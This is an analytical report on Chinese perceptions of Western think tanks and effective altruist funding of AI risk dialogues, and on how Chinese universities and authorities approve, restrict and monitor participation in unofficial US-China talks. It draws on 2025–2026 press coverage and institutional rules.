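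Cheng Li made much the same point in 2017 at a Beijing discussion of Chinese think tanks, published as *中国智库：影响力构建与提升*. He thought Chinese scholars were mistaken to see independence as the defining feature of Western think tanks, since many were openly partisan and RAND did research for its clients. He called independence relative, an ideal that Brookings pursued but might not fully achieve. Li was speaking for Brookings, so his view is only partly a Chinese one, but he was also correcting people who he thought had too high an opinion of his employer. At the same event, Wang Lili suggested that seeking too much publicity also threatened American think tanks' independence. She said it made their scholars hard to tell from television pundits and their research shallower.

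American think tank experts' opinions on China also vary by issue. In *美国智库对华政策的认知、根源及其应对* (2023), Zhou compared the writings of 18 experts at six mainstream American think tanks on overall strategy, military security, trade and technology, and Taiwan. He found that their views were converging in general but still differed on particular issues, and he judged that a consensus on China policy was far from complete. The sample is small and he chose the experts as representative, so we can't infer from it how common each opinion is. He also studied what the experts think of China, not who, if anyone, directs them, so agreement among them wouldn't show that they lack independence.

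Li and Huang (2022), in *Turning Right*, also studied the political leanings of leading American think tanks on China. Both work at state-linked research institutes, and their title indicates that they see a shift to the right. A reader in Beijing who accepts this view will not be much reassured by proof that nobody gives Brookings orders, because a think tank can become hostile to China on its own.

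### What "independent" means at a state institute

Many of the scholars making these judgments answer to the party-state themselves. At the 2015 forum, Hu Angang of Tsinghua named both the central Party and government leadership and the people as his institute's clients. Fu Ying, then a senior legislator and now a participant in AI talks, wanted Chinese think tanks to give better advice and help the public understand the government's intentions. Wu Tian, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks elite institutes supported by the Party and state have a duty to explain China's peaceful aims to the world, a role few American scholars would publicly describe as their job.

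Chinese institutes also differ in how they influence the leadership. Wang Lili said that much of the work of university think tanks goes to leaders as internal reports (内参) and never appears in public. Li Yang's academy sends its most important reports to only forty-odd readers. An author may be quite candid in such a report, but outsiders cannot check this.

"Independent" can mean several things in this system, and sometimes it refers only to funding. Jiang Chunli called the China Center for International Economic Exchanges "truly" independent because it received no state funding, although its founding members included officials. Ke said that Charhar took no money from the government or from foreign foundations. Wang Huiyao, who was chairing the session, then reminded him that Charhar's chairman held a post in China's official political advisory body.

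Fang Ning, a political scientist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was more concerned about private interests. He told the 2017 discussion that some Chinese researchers now spoke for property developers or particular ministries, and that he hoped his own institute could instead consider the long-term interest of the whole country. On this view, a state institute may be more independent than a privately funded one because it owes nothing to a rich donor. The weakness of this argument is that someone has to define the national interest, and in China the Party claims that right.

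Other scholars judge independence by how a scholar thinks. Ke had just called Brookings the least independent, but he concluded that real independence meant an independent spirit and scientific methods, and that Brookings qualified by this standard. Li Yang appealed to the old ideal of the official who works for the emperor but tells him the truth even if it kills him. He said Party leaders' offices sometimes telephoned to ask why his academy had said something, and that the academy then held meetings about it but stood by whatever it thought correct. Some colleagues had been punished for opposing the country's population policy, and he thought events had proved them right.

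None of these speakers seems to expect an influential institute to be fully independent of its government. Liu Yawei of the Carter Center called independence the basic principle of a think tank, but also said that people working within China's system could not be completely independent. In *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks*, Hayward (2018) notes that Western observers distrust Chinese think tanks for this reason and argues for studying them in their own political context. Chinese scholars who think this way about their own institutes are unlikely to be shocked that Brookings has close ties to the US government.

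Chinese scholars can also point to the Institute for China-America Studies, the Washington think tank that published Chance (2016), *Think Tanks in the United States*. It describes itself as independent and, in the same sentence, names a foundation in China as its funder. An American who doubts its independence should understand why a Chinese official might have similar doubts about Brookings.

### The uses of being close to Washington

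Closeness to government may even be part of Brookings's appeal. In 2011 a Chinese newspaper introduced its interview with Cheng Li, *智囊机构要少些"将军"，多些研究人才*, by praising Brookings for its close relations with the American government and its vital influence on policy. In 2015 the media executive Zhou Zhixing, who visited Brookings every year, said that it had unusual influence in the Obama administration.

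Kenneth Lieberthal, a Brookings scholar who had advised Clinton on Asia, told the 2015 forum that when US-China relations were in serious trouble, Chinese representatives came to Brookings for closed meetings to discuss how American officials saw the problem and where the red lines were. The Americans could then talk frankly to their own government. Xia Yu, an editor at the state news agency Xinhua, said that he had signed off on all the material from Lieberthal that Xinhua submitted between 2010 and 2012. Xinhua sends the Chinese leadership thousands of internal reports a year, so some of Lieberthal's views probably reached it. His connections in Washington made his views more worth reporting.

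Cheng Li listed Wang Jisi, Yuan Peng, Jia Qingguo and Wu Xinbo, all leading Chinese specialists on foreign affairs, among Brookings' former visiting scholars, and Wang Lili spent a year there. Having seen the institution from the inside, they have better informed and possibly more favorable opinions of it.

The same closeness also caused suspicion. Qi Ye, who directed the Brookings-Tsinghua Center, told the forum that friends kept asking him why Americans would pay to help the Chinese government make policy, and whether they wanted to influence it or collect information. He was tired of explaining, and he was hearing the question more and more. Lieberthal's answer acknowledged that Americans had a stake in the outcome. He said Chinese policy affects them, so they want it to be good and want to understand it.

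The Safe AI Forum's appeal probably depends less on access to Washington than on the expertise of the scientists who attend.

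## Do Chinese observers see effective altruism as a source of bias?

Open Philanthropy, the Safe AI Forum's largest known donor, has also paid for American research on how to control advanced computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and Chinese officials see these export controls as plainly meant to contain China. A Chinese critic could therefore argue that the funders of AI risk talks are also helping to keep China from getting AI. Parts of this argument are true, but Chinese critics seem to direct it at an American AI company rather than the conveners.

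### The case against the donors

In the strongest version of the argument, effective altruists fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, so they want trustworthy people to develop it slowly. They fund think tanks in Washington that study how to control chips, while AI companies run by their friends lobby to deny those chips to China. They also fund meetings in Europe and Shanghai where Chinese scientists sign statements about the dangers of AI. On this view, America gains if export controls make China fall behind for lack of computing power, and it also gains, with Chinese scientists' help, if the meetings lead China to hold itself back.

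The donor confirms part of the link to chip policy. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published just before it dropped the name Open Philanthropy, lists grants that its staff consider successful. These include support for the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation to explore "on-chip enforcement mechanisms", among other subjects. They also include support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which compiles data on semiconductors.

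An on-chip mechanism is a feature built into a chip that could, for example, reveal the chip's location or limit what its owner can do with it. American officials could use it to catch smugglers. Two rival governments could also use it to check that each was keeping an agreement on AI, so research on it need not be directed against China. The donor's account does not mention export controls. But the critic's reading is not far-fetched, because researchers at the Georgetown centre recommended in 2021 that America and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

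The corporate part of the argument is easier to verify. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, openly supports the controls. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended maintaining and strengthening them. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to get safety right (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Chhabra addressed a Senate subcommittee as the company's head of national security (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025), and a Chinese reader would notice that job title.

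Anthropic also has close personal ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer is not a hostile source, as it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, once shared a home with Karnofsky but says he is not part of the movement. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

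The Forum shares a donor with chip researchers, and the donor has friends at a company that wants chip controls. These links do not show that the Forum shares the company's purpose, and no published grant record contains a request for the Forum to promote export controls.

Funding AI safety talks and supporting chip controls may even conflict. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, argues in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. If he is right, a donor that pays for talks and also helps the case for controls is partly undermining its own work, which makes it less likely that the two are parts of a single plot.

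A weaker version of the argument holds up. The donor's grants reflect a belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and this belief can influence a dialogue even if nobody gives orders. Organisers who hold it will probably put loss of human control ahead of China's access to chips on the agenda, and may not notice they have made a choice. That would make the dialogue less impartial, and a Chinese guest could reasonably object.

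Coefficient Giving's own staff write that a funder's identity matters in policy work. They say that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European funders, and that many of their leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. By this reasoning, a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists would benefit from some Chinese funding. The case against effective altruist donors applies much less to the Brookings dialogue, which has no known funder from the movement.

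The Forum's link to Anthropic could become more direct. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though they can change their minds. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cites an estimate that donations by the company and its staff could eventually reach about $156 billion. If any of this money goes to a convener, critics will be able to point to that funding instead of to a donor the convener shares with Anthropic.

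### What Chinese critics complain about

Anthropic became very unpopular in China during 2026, which led to much of the bad press about effective altruism there. In May the company published a paper urging Washington to tighten chip controls to preserve a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which accused Anthropic of advising the American government on how to contain China's AI sector. The article attributed this entirely to commercial interest, arguing that Anthropic's models were expensive, DeepSeek's were cheap, and Anthropic wanted political help against its competitors.

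The reporters did not mention effective altruism here, though they easily could have. They based the containment charge only on a company's commercial interest.

Relations worsened in the summer. In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude, and Alibaba responded by making its staff uninstall Anthropic's programming tool. TMTPost's *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇*, published in July, called Anthropic a heretic that had made enemies of the whole world. In August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account run by China's state broadcaster, asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". By September TMTPost was complaining, in *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), that the company's talk of AI safety looked more and more like a business.

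That month Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically and readers were overwhelmingly supportive. ChinaTalk concluded, largely from the viral post and the people who chose to comment on it, that Chinese AI researchers were starting to see their American counterparts as driven only by anti-Chinese ideology. This matters for the conveners because they might invite these researchers.

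Some writers discussed effective altruism by name. Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), an October article on a technology news site, described Anthropic's staff as people who fear both that AI will exterminate humanity and that Claude is suffering. It also described an experiment in which Claude gave $4,000 to AI safety, animal welfare and poverty relief, the favourite causes of effective altruists. The complaint was mostly that these people were strange and that their beliefs conflicted with their profits. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), published after the listing, made that strangeness its whole theme, with a title that likens the company to a horror-film creature that can almost pass for human.

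Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026) went further, changing one character in the Chinese term for effective altruism, 有效利他 (literally "effectively benefiting others"), to make 有效排他 ("effectively excluding others"). Its complaint is about elitism and corporate power. It accuses an elite in San Francisco of appealing to the welfare of all humanity to excuse itself from ordinary rules, while deciding who may use powerful AI. All three Huxiu articles came from the same WeChat account, 动察Beating, so they are better counted as one source than as three.

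Other coverage was less hostile. TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想* (2026) explained in two parts how effective altruism influences Silicon Valley. TMTPost probably did not expect its readers to know the movement, since the first part alone ran to more than 8,000 characters. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), analysed an essay by Amodei as a policy programme. It noted that the American government had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models the day after the essay appeared.

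The Chinese commentary group 心智觀察所 came closest to the full suspicion. The first part of its six-part series, *起底Anthropic（一）*, appeared on the Hong Kong news site HK01 on the day of the listing. The group calls Anthropic an "ideological monster" and argues that ordinary business sense cannot explain its conduct, because it even campaigns against the interests of Nvidia, which supplies its chips. The group thinks the Washington establishment adopted the movement's people and money to preserve American hegemony. It sees the chip controls as a result of the ideology, which is nearly the reverse of what Science and Technology Daily's reporters had argued in the spring.

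Much of the essay is unsourced, and some of it is plainly exaggerated. It presents a 2011 flowchart by Geoff Anders, an early figure in effective altruism, as the movement's plan to take over the world, although it acknowledges that mainstream effective altruists later distanced themselves from him. It also claims that the movement's money has absorbed RAND. Open Philanthropy did fund RAND's work on AI, but RAND gets most of its income from the American government.

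The essay comes close to discussing the conveners once, when it mentions that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became Anthropic's head of global affairs in August 2026, had previously been president of the Carnegie Endowment. It uses his career to show Anthropic's influence in Washington and does not discuss who pays for meetings with Chinese scientists.

| Who complains | Where | When in 2026 | Main complaint |
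|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporters | Science and Technology Daily | May–June | Containment, explained by corporate interest |
| 脑极体, a technology writer | TMTPost | July | Quarrels with Chinese companies and nearly everyone else |
| The state broadcaster's account | Yuyuan Tantian | August | Surveillance and hegemony |
| Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek | Personal blog, reported by ChinaTalk | September | Corporate control of the best AI |
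| 定焦One, a business account | TMTPost | September | Corporate interest presented as safety |
| 动察Beating | Huxiu | October–November | Strangeness, hypocrisy and elitism |
| 心智觀察所 | HK01 | November | Ideology in the service of containment |

None of these complaints is aimed at the Safe AI Forum, IDAIS or the Brookings dialogue. Applying them to the conveners means extending criticism of the company to the effective altruism movement, and then to the movement's grantees. A hostile writer could easily make that connection, but the idea that Chinese observers might make it is still an inference.

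Officials in Washington hold almost the opposite suspicion. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reports that critics in the Trump administration think effective altruists' warnings could slow American AI in its competition with China. Official Defense Department accounts spread the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". This hostility makes the movement an unlikely tool of the American government. 心智觀察所 answers that the movement serves an older foreign-policy establishment and that the present administration is temporary. This answer is convenient, but it has some basis, since several of Anthropic's senior policy staff worked for Barack Obama or Joe Biden.

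### A foreign movement with some Chinese donors

Effective altruism could also put Chinese people off simply because it is foreign. A pseudonymous Chinese writer argued this on an English-language internet forum in 2023. The writer reported that Chinese colleagues found AI risk interesting and would consider working on it if the pay were good. But effective altruism had less appeal, because people around the writer thought it naive to want to change the world, looked down on volunteering and saw little reason to give their earnings to strangers. The writer concluded that AI safety would make no progress in China until it separated itself from the movement.

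The same writer came close to making the containment argument. The post imagined a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few Americans wanted treaties to limit AI, just as their country was doing its best to cripple China's AI, and that he believed they were sincere. The writer thought no scientist would say this. But the writer was objecting to American policy, and the imagined conversation did not mention who funded the Americans.

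Other forum users challenged the post. One complained that it offered almost no evidence and suggested citing Chinese newspapers. Another, who had done business in China, accepted most of the post but thought that Chinese leaders with engineering backgrounds might take a technical case for caution more seriously than Western politicians would. A third doubted that Chinese people objected to doing good for their community.

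This exchange is weak evidence. Nobody can check who wrote the post, and it generalises from some colleagues and acquaintances to China as a whole. Chinese people who argue about AI in English on a Western forum are also unlikely to resemble the professors and former officials whom the conveners invite. The post is useful mainly for the hypothesis that the movement might be a burden in China for reasons unrelated to America.

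A Chinese effective altruism group provides some evidence both for and against this hypothesis. The group sought $70,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, in a proposal titled *EA Community Building Initiative in China*. It said that most of its funding came from wealthy individuals in China, so at least some Chinese donors like effective altruism. But the group withheld its name and most details of its work, and it preferred to build a movement adapted to China rather than translate Western material.

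The group did not explain why it wanted anonymity. When someone asked how it guarded against corruption, it replied that it was quite transparent on its Chinese platforms but could not name them on the site. It seems more worried about foreigners connecting it with China, or Chinese officials connecting it with foreigners, than about Chinese readers seeing its ideas. Worrying about officials would be sensible, given what the police can do to people who mishandle foreign money. This all comes from the group's own appeal for funds, and one cautious charity's account is not enough to show how Chinese scholars regard the movement.

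### Whose worry is it now?

Western warnings about AI have found a large Chinese audience. Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years (*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, AI Frontiers, 2026). He estimates that two of the essays, *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, each reached more than a million readers. Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position on what they reported. He describes the general pattern as serious and sympathetic, and one popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

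The sympathy may have depended on what the Chinese sources left out. Only 43% of them mentioned competition between America and China, though it is central to all four essays. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. One financial news site translated almost all of his essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Duff thinks editors and contributors probably made these changes without orders from the state.

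Neutral coverage also isn't approval. Most of the outlets were technology and financial media, and there was little coverage in state-affiliated ones. Duff did the research on a fellowship at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has also funded. That is no reason to doubt his numbers, but a suspicious reader in Beijing might raise it as a concern.

His study reflects a calmer time because it came out in May 2026, four days after Anthropic's paper on chip controls. The anger in the following months was about chips, fake accounts and bans on Chinese users, so Chinese readers could turn against Amodei without deciding that he was wrong about the dangers of AI.

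There is good evidence that many Chinese experts and officials share at least some of this concern, so a Chinese scientist who attends IDAIS because she is worried about AI did not necessarily get the worry from an American donor. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, included the possibility that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two leading Chinese scholars of AI governance, joined an American senator's panel on existential risk in April 2026, and Xi has asked for AI to remain under human control. Duff expects that participants in unofficial dialogues can now skip the basic explanations and discuss what governments should do.

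People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, is gloomy about AI himself: he expects it to surpass him in his own speciality within a year, and he feels trapped in a race he would rather not run. His remedy is to give everyone the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Many Western AI safety researchers regard that as dangerous, because nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has released it.

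The donors probably matter least when a dialogue is about whether AI is dangerous. They matter more when the participants discuss limits on open models or ways of tracking chips, which could hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. A sceptical Chinese guest would have good reason to ask who paid for such a meeting.

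## How does Beijing control who takes part in unofficial talks?

Chinese invitees usually need permission to attend unofficial talks. Suppose a Western convener invites a professor at a state university, a researcher at a private AI company and a retired diplomat to a three-day meeting on AI risk in London. The professor's university has written rules for most of what she must do. The restrictions on the company researcher are newer, and outsiders know about them mainly through journalists' anonymous sources. Very little is public about how the diplomat gets permission.

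### The professor

Chinese academics need *shenpi* (审批), or review and approval, for most dealings with foreigners. *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang 2022) explains that staff apply to their university's international office for each activity, and that some applications go on to the government. Around 2019 the education ministry let 75 leading universities make their own decisions on visits abroad and invitations to foreign scholars. The reform did not cover attending or organising conferences, and a private dialogue in London could plausibly count as either a visit or a conference.

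Ministry rules from 2015 limit the trip to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, with no more than six people in a group. The professor may not bring her husband or accept an invitation from a foreign embassy in China. Zhang traces these seemingly political limits mainly to Xi's campaign against corruption, which was meant to stop officials wasting public money.

Since 2020 several universities have required staff to apply even when a foreign meeting is online, fifteen days before attending one and three months before organising one. Zhang could not find a national order, but the universities used almost identical wording, so they were probably following one. According to its 2021 guide, Beijing Normal University has staff apply for online meetings through its website for official trips abroad. On Tsinghua's form for online meetings, applicants enter the organiser, its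 country and their reason for attending, and the university's computer system adds their political affiliation.

Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that the authorities have held academics' passports for years. This is a press account rather than a published rule, so practice may well vary between universities.

She may not take classified papers or devices abroad. Tsinghua's secrecy pledge, which conference organisers sign as part of the university's approval procedure, also forbids them to discuss state secrets in any place the foreign side provides, which would include a convener's meeting room. The Counter-Espionage Law is a further reason for caution, because since 2023 it has covered documents and data that concern national security and interests, even if they are unclassified. In 2018 the Yunnan Academy of Social Sciences told its scholars to study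 this law and the laws on secrecy and national security before they travelled or dealt with foreigners.

A Chinese scholar who attends talks abroad may have to report on what she heard when she returns. A commentary on Aisixiang, a Chinese website for scholarly essays, acknowledged that some scholars report to the government after visiting the United States. The writer added that some American experts do the same, and thought both countries should welcome this because it helps their governments avoid misjudging each other.

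### Jia Qingguo's complaint

The most detailed Chinese criticism of these controls comes from Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University. In March 2021 he submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an official advisory body to which he belonged. He wrote that some institutions required approval for any meeting with a foreigner, required a detailed written report afterwards, and allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner. A convener and its Chinese partner would struggle to prepare a regular dialogue under that limit.

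Jia also described a two-person rule. In the Chinese text that Zhang quotes, this means that at least two people must go to a meeting together, so each can act as a witness to what the other said. South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’* instead translated the rule as needing two people's approval.

Jia accepted that exchanges with political or security risks needed some controls, and proposed keeping the approval requirement for the few scholars with access to confidential information. Under his proposal, universities and think tanks would decide for themselves whether to hold international conferences, as six universities had been able to do between 2001 and 2007. His main argument was that scholars who cannot meet foreigners give the government worse advice. Some had missed conferences because their approval came too late, and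 others had less reason to organise one because approval took so long.

An English version appeared the next month as Jia (2021), *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories*. It credits the text to the advisory body's newspaper and leaves out the two-person rule and the limit on repeat meetings. In it, Jia still complains that "some departments" have made exchanges much harder, but the article gives more space to how scholars can help by explaining China's policies abroad. Jia later made a similar case, according to Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts*.

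In *Jia Qingguo--Report to CPPCC on Restrictions to Academic Exchanges*, Backer (2021) thought some reform was likely but did not expect it to reduce state management much. When Peking University revised its rules on international conferences eighteen months later, it still required the education ministry to approve the conferences.

Zhang calls Jia's examples anecdotal and points out that Jia was probably describing his own field, international relations, which is more political than the natural sciences. Many of the scientists at IDAIS work in a less political field, although their research may be more secret.

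Some scholars may prefer not to apply for permission. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, says that colleagues are especially reluctant to join international debates on sensitive questions because it is hard to sound convincing abroad while keeping to the official line. Officials, other academics or social media users at home may attack them for what they say. The economist Chen Wenling has asked for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" to protect scholars who speak abroad. If a guest declined, the convener would not know whether anyone had refused her permission.

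### The company researcher

Researchers at private AI companies used to be freer to travel. Some had to tell the authorities about foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The Journal's sources said officials feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the Americans might detain executives as bargaining chips (Timsina 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at America's request in 2018. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs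 to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that travellers had to report their contacts in detail when they came back.

GZERO Media (2025) stressed that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and other technology hubs had issued only warnings, not an official ban. It is unclear which countries the advice covered. Timsina mentions only the United States, whereas The Asia Business Daily mentions Western countries in general. The difference matters for IDAIS because it has held most of its meetings in Europe.

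The authorities went further in 2026:

| When | What the authorities did | Status | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Told AI leaders to avoid the United States | Advice | Anonymous sources |
| Reported in May 2026 | Required selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms to get approval before going abroad | Approval requirement | Anonymous sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Brought in exit bans for people who might endanger industrial or technological security | Formal ban on individuals | Government regulation, as news agencies reported it |
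| Reported in late September 2026 | Required approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives too | Approval requirement | Anonymous sources |

The authorities decide who needs travel approval based on people's importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to Bloomberg's sources. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) notes that even the wider requirement, which covers short trips by relatives, is not an outright ban.

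The September regulation is a separate measure. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes it as sweeping restrictions on Chinese citizens. The Korean news site iNews24 attributes it to the State Council, China's cabinet, which said the regulation was meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests. According to a Kyodo report summarised by the Thai news site RYT9, the commerce ministry and other agencies can stop people from leaving. The rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but it was still unclear how officials would enforce them.

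The authorities had already stopped people from leaving before these rules took effect. While investigating Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, they barred two of Manus's founders from going abroad, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg cites.

A researcher on the list needs approval to go to London, whether for a safety dialogue or a holiday. State-owned companies commonly keep their senior executives' passports, but it is unclear whether private AI companies now do too.

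A company researcher who is allowed to travel may still not be free to say what she thinks. Karman Lucero, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that few Chinese AI experts and company heads have dared to contradict national policy since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. He was explaining why China's leaders do not leave official AI talks to technical experts, and he still expected unofficial talks to achieve more. But company researchers who attend unofficial talks work in the same political climate.

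The United States also keeps Chinese guests away, so a Chinese scientist's absence from a meeting in California may be the result of an American decision. The Aisixiang commentary responded to a New York Times report that about thirty Chinese social scientists, heads of academic institutions and policy experts had lost their American visas or had them placed under review in one year. Wei Zongyou of Fudan University argued in 2019 that American think tanks, Congress and the Trump administration had together turned against such exchanges. The two systems are not equivalent, since American professors do not normally need their government's permission to attend a conference in Beijing, though Americans with security clearances have to report foreign travel.

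### The retired diplomat

The diplomat is almost certainly still a member of the Communist Party, so its rules on contact with foreigners probably still apply to him. A code of conduct from 1981 forbids personal relationships with foreigners. Zhang points out that most academic exchange with China over the past four decades would have been impossible if anyone had enforced this literally. But because nearly everyone breaks the rule, an official who later wants to punish someone can use it as a reason.

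Retired officials often take posts at universities or institutes. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, advises the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body for unofficial diplomacy with close links to the foreign ministry. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, is a professor. Their new institutions presumably handle the approvals, but this is a guess, and any claim about who keeps retired officials' passports would be one too.

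### When the meeting is in China

When the meeting is held in China, Chinese guests do not have to travel abroad, but the Chinese host needs approval for the conference. If a foreign nonprofit is involved, the host must also file with the police.

Under the education ministry's rules for universities, the ministry approves ordinary conferences and the State Council approves major ones. A conference can count as major because of its size, but a small one also needs the State Council's approval if it concerns China's core interests, major sensitive questions or important international issues. The ministry must consult the foreign ministry or other departments about any conference on a sensitive or ideological subject, or with guests such as Western legislators. These rules appear in an undated text on the website of the China University of Mining and Technology.

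If a foreign organisation takes part, the host must first find out its "true intentions" (真实意图). It then submits the organisation's charter and structure, its previous activities, its political background and its attitude to China. It must also check whether the organisation has treated Taiwan as a separate country. Changzhou University's rules of January 2025 still cite 2006 ministry rules with almost the same title, so the requirement may well be twenty years old.

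Tsinghua's procedure is a good example because CISS, Brookings' partner, belongs to the university. It covers conferences, seminars and exchanges, online or in person, that involve people from two or more countries. The organiser fills in a form, and the department's staff and the officers responsible for foreign affairs and secrecy check it. The university's international office also checks the form, may ask other departments, such as propaganda, to agree, and then sends it to the authorities above the university. The form must reach them at least three months before the organiser announces or commits to a conference, or four months if the conference is sensitive.

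The form requires the organiser to name the sponsors and describe any foreign nonprofit or foundation among them. The organiser also lists the participants with their employers and nationalities, and submits a detailed agenda. A separate security checklist includes confirming the foreign experts' backgrounds. The organiser must have the papers reviewed for secrets. If the subject is sensitive, every Chinese speaker also needs a certificate from her employer stating that her paper contains nothing secret or sensitive. During the conference, the organiser is supposed to monitor what speakers say and report any problem to the secrecy and international offices.

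If Tsinghua applied these rules to a Brookings session on its campus, officials would see who was paying, who was coming and what they planned to discuss before Brookings could announce the session. The rules cover conferences in general, so a particular AI dialogue may not have gone through every step.

Other institutions have different rules. Peking University's rules mainly cover conferences with people from three or more countries, but it handles two-country meetings similarly. Jiangsu province exempts two-country meetings from the international conference procedure, according to criteria posted by Nanjing Forestry University. In 2023, the China Association for Science and Technology told the scientific societies under it that they need a collective decision by their leaders and at least a month's notice.

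In its guide for conference organisers, Peking University also tells them that, in principle, they should not invite serving or former foreign politicians or diplomats, and that they should ask the education ministry separately if they really need to. In 2019 the university's School of International Studies extended this rule to serving foreign officials and military personnel. An organiser who wanted former American officials at a Track II meeting there might need an exception for some of them, and a Track 1.5 meeting would be harder still to arrange.

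Describing a conference as natural science can also spare its host some political checks. Southwest Jiaotong University requires social science conferences to register on a system for ideological work, but exempts natural science ones. At Zhejiang A&F University, the Party's propaganda department vets conferences in the humanities and social sciences. A workshop on testing AI models could reasonably count as natural science, but one on treaties about them probably could not. IDAIS scientists discuss both, so a Chinese host has some choice in how to describe a meeting.

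### Who was on two delegations

Published delegation lists show who attended, but not whom the authorities refused or whom nobody thought to invite. Two lists from 2025 name every Chinese participant, or at least the most prominent ones, but neither is from a dialogue run by the Safe AI Forum or Brookings.

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held the third meeting of its AI dialogue with Americans by video on 28 February 2025. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names eight people on the Chinese side. It names only two people on the American side, the chairs Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary.

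The other dialogue, on the digital economy, met in Beijing that October. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, convened it with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists sixteen Chinese and eight American participants.

| Chinese participants, by the posts listed | AI dialogue, February 2025 | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 |
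|---|---|---|
| Universities and state research bodies | 3 | 9 |
| Former officials | 2 | 0 |
| Companies and investment funds | 2 | 3 |
| Industry associations | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 1 (the convener's president) | 1 (a cybersecurity institute) |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

Jiang Xiaojuan counts here as a former official, though she is also a professor. The table understates how many participants had worked for the government, because people do not always list their old jobs. Wang Chao, who chaired the Chinese side in February, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xu Lin, who led the October delegation, was a senior official at the state planning agency. The Americans also left out old jobs. Dennis Blair, their leader in October, is listed as a visiting professor, but he was once director of national intelligence, which did not keep him out of a dialogue in Beijing.

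Nobody is on both Chinese lists, but Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has people on each. Its dean, Xue Lan, attended in February, and his colleagues Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng attended in October. This may be because the authorities prefer people they already know, or because China has few experts on AI governance who are comfortable in such meetings.

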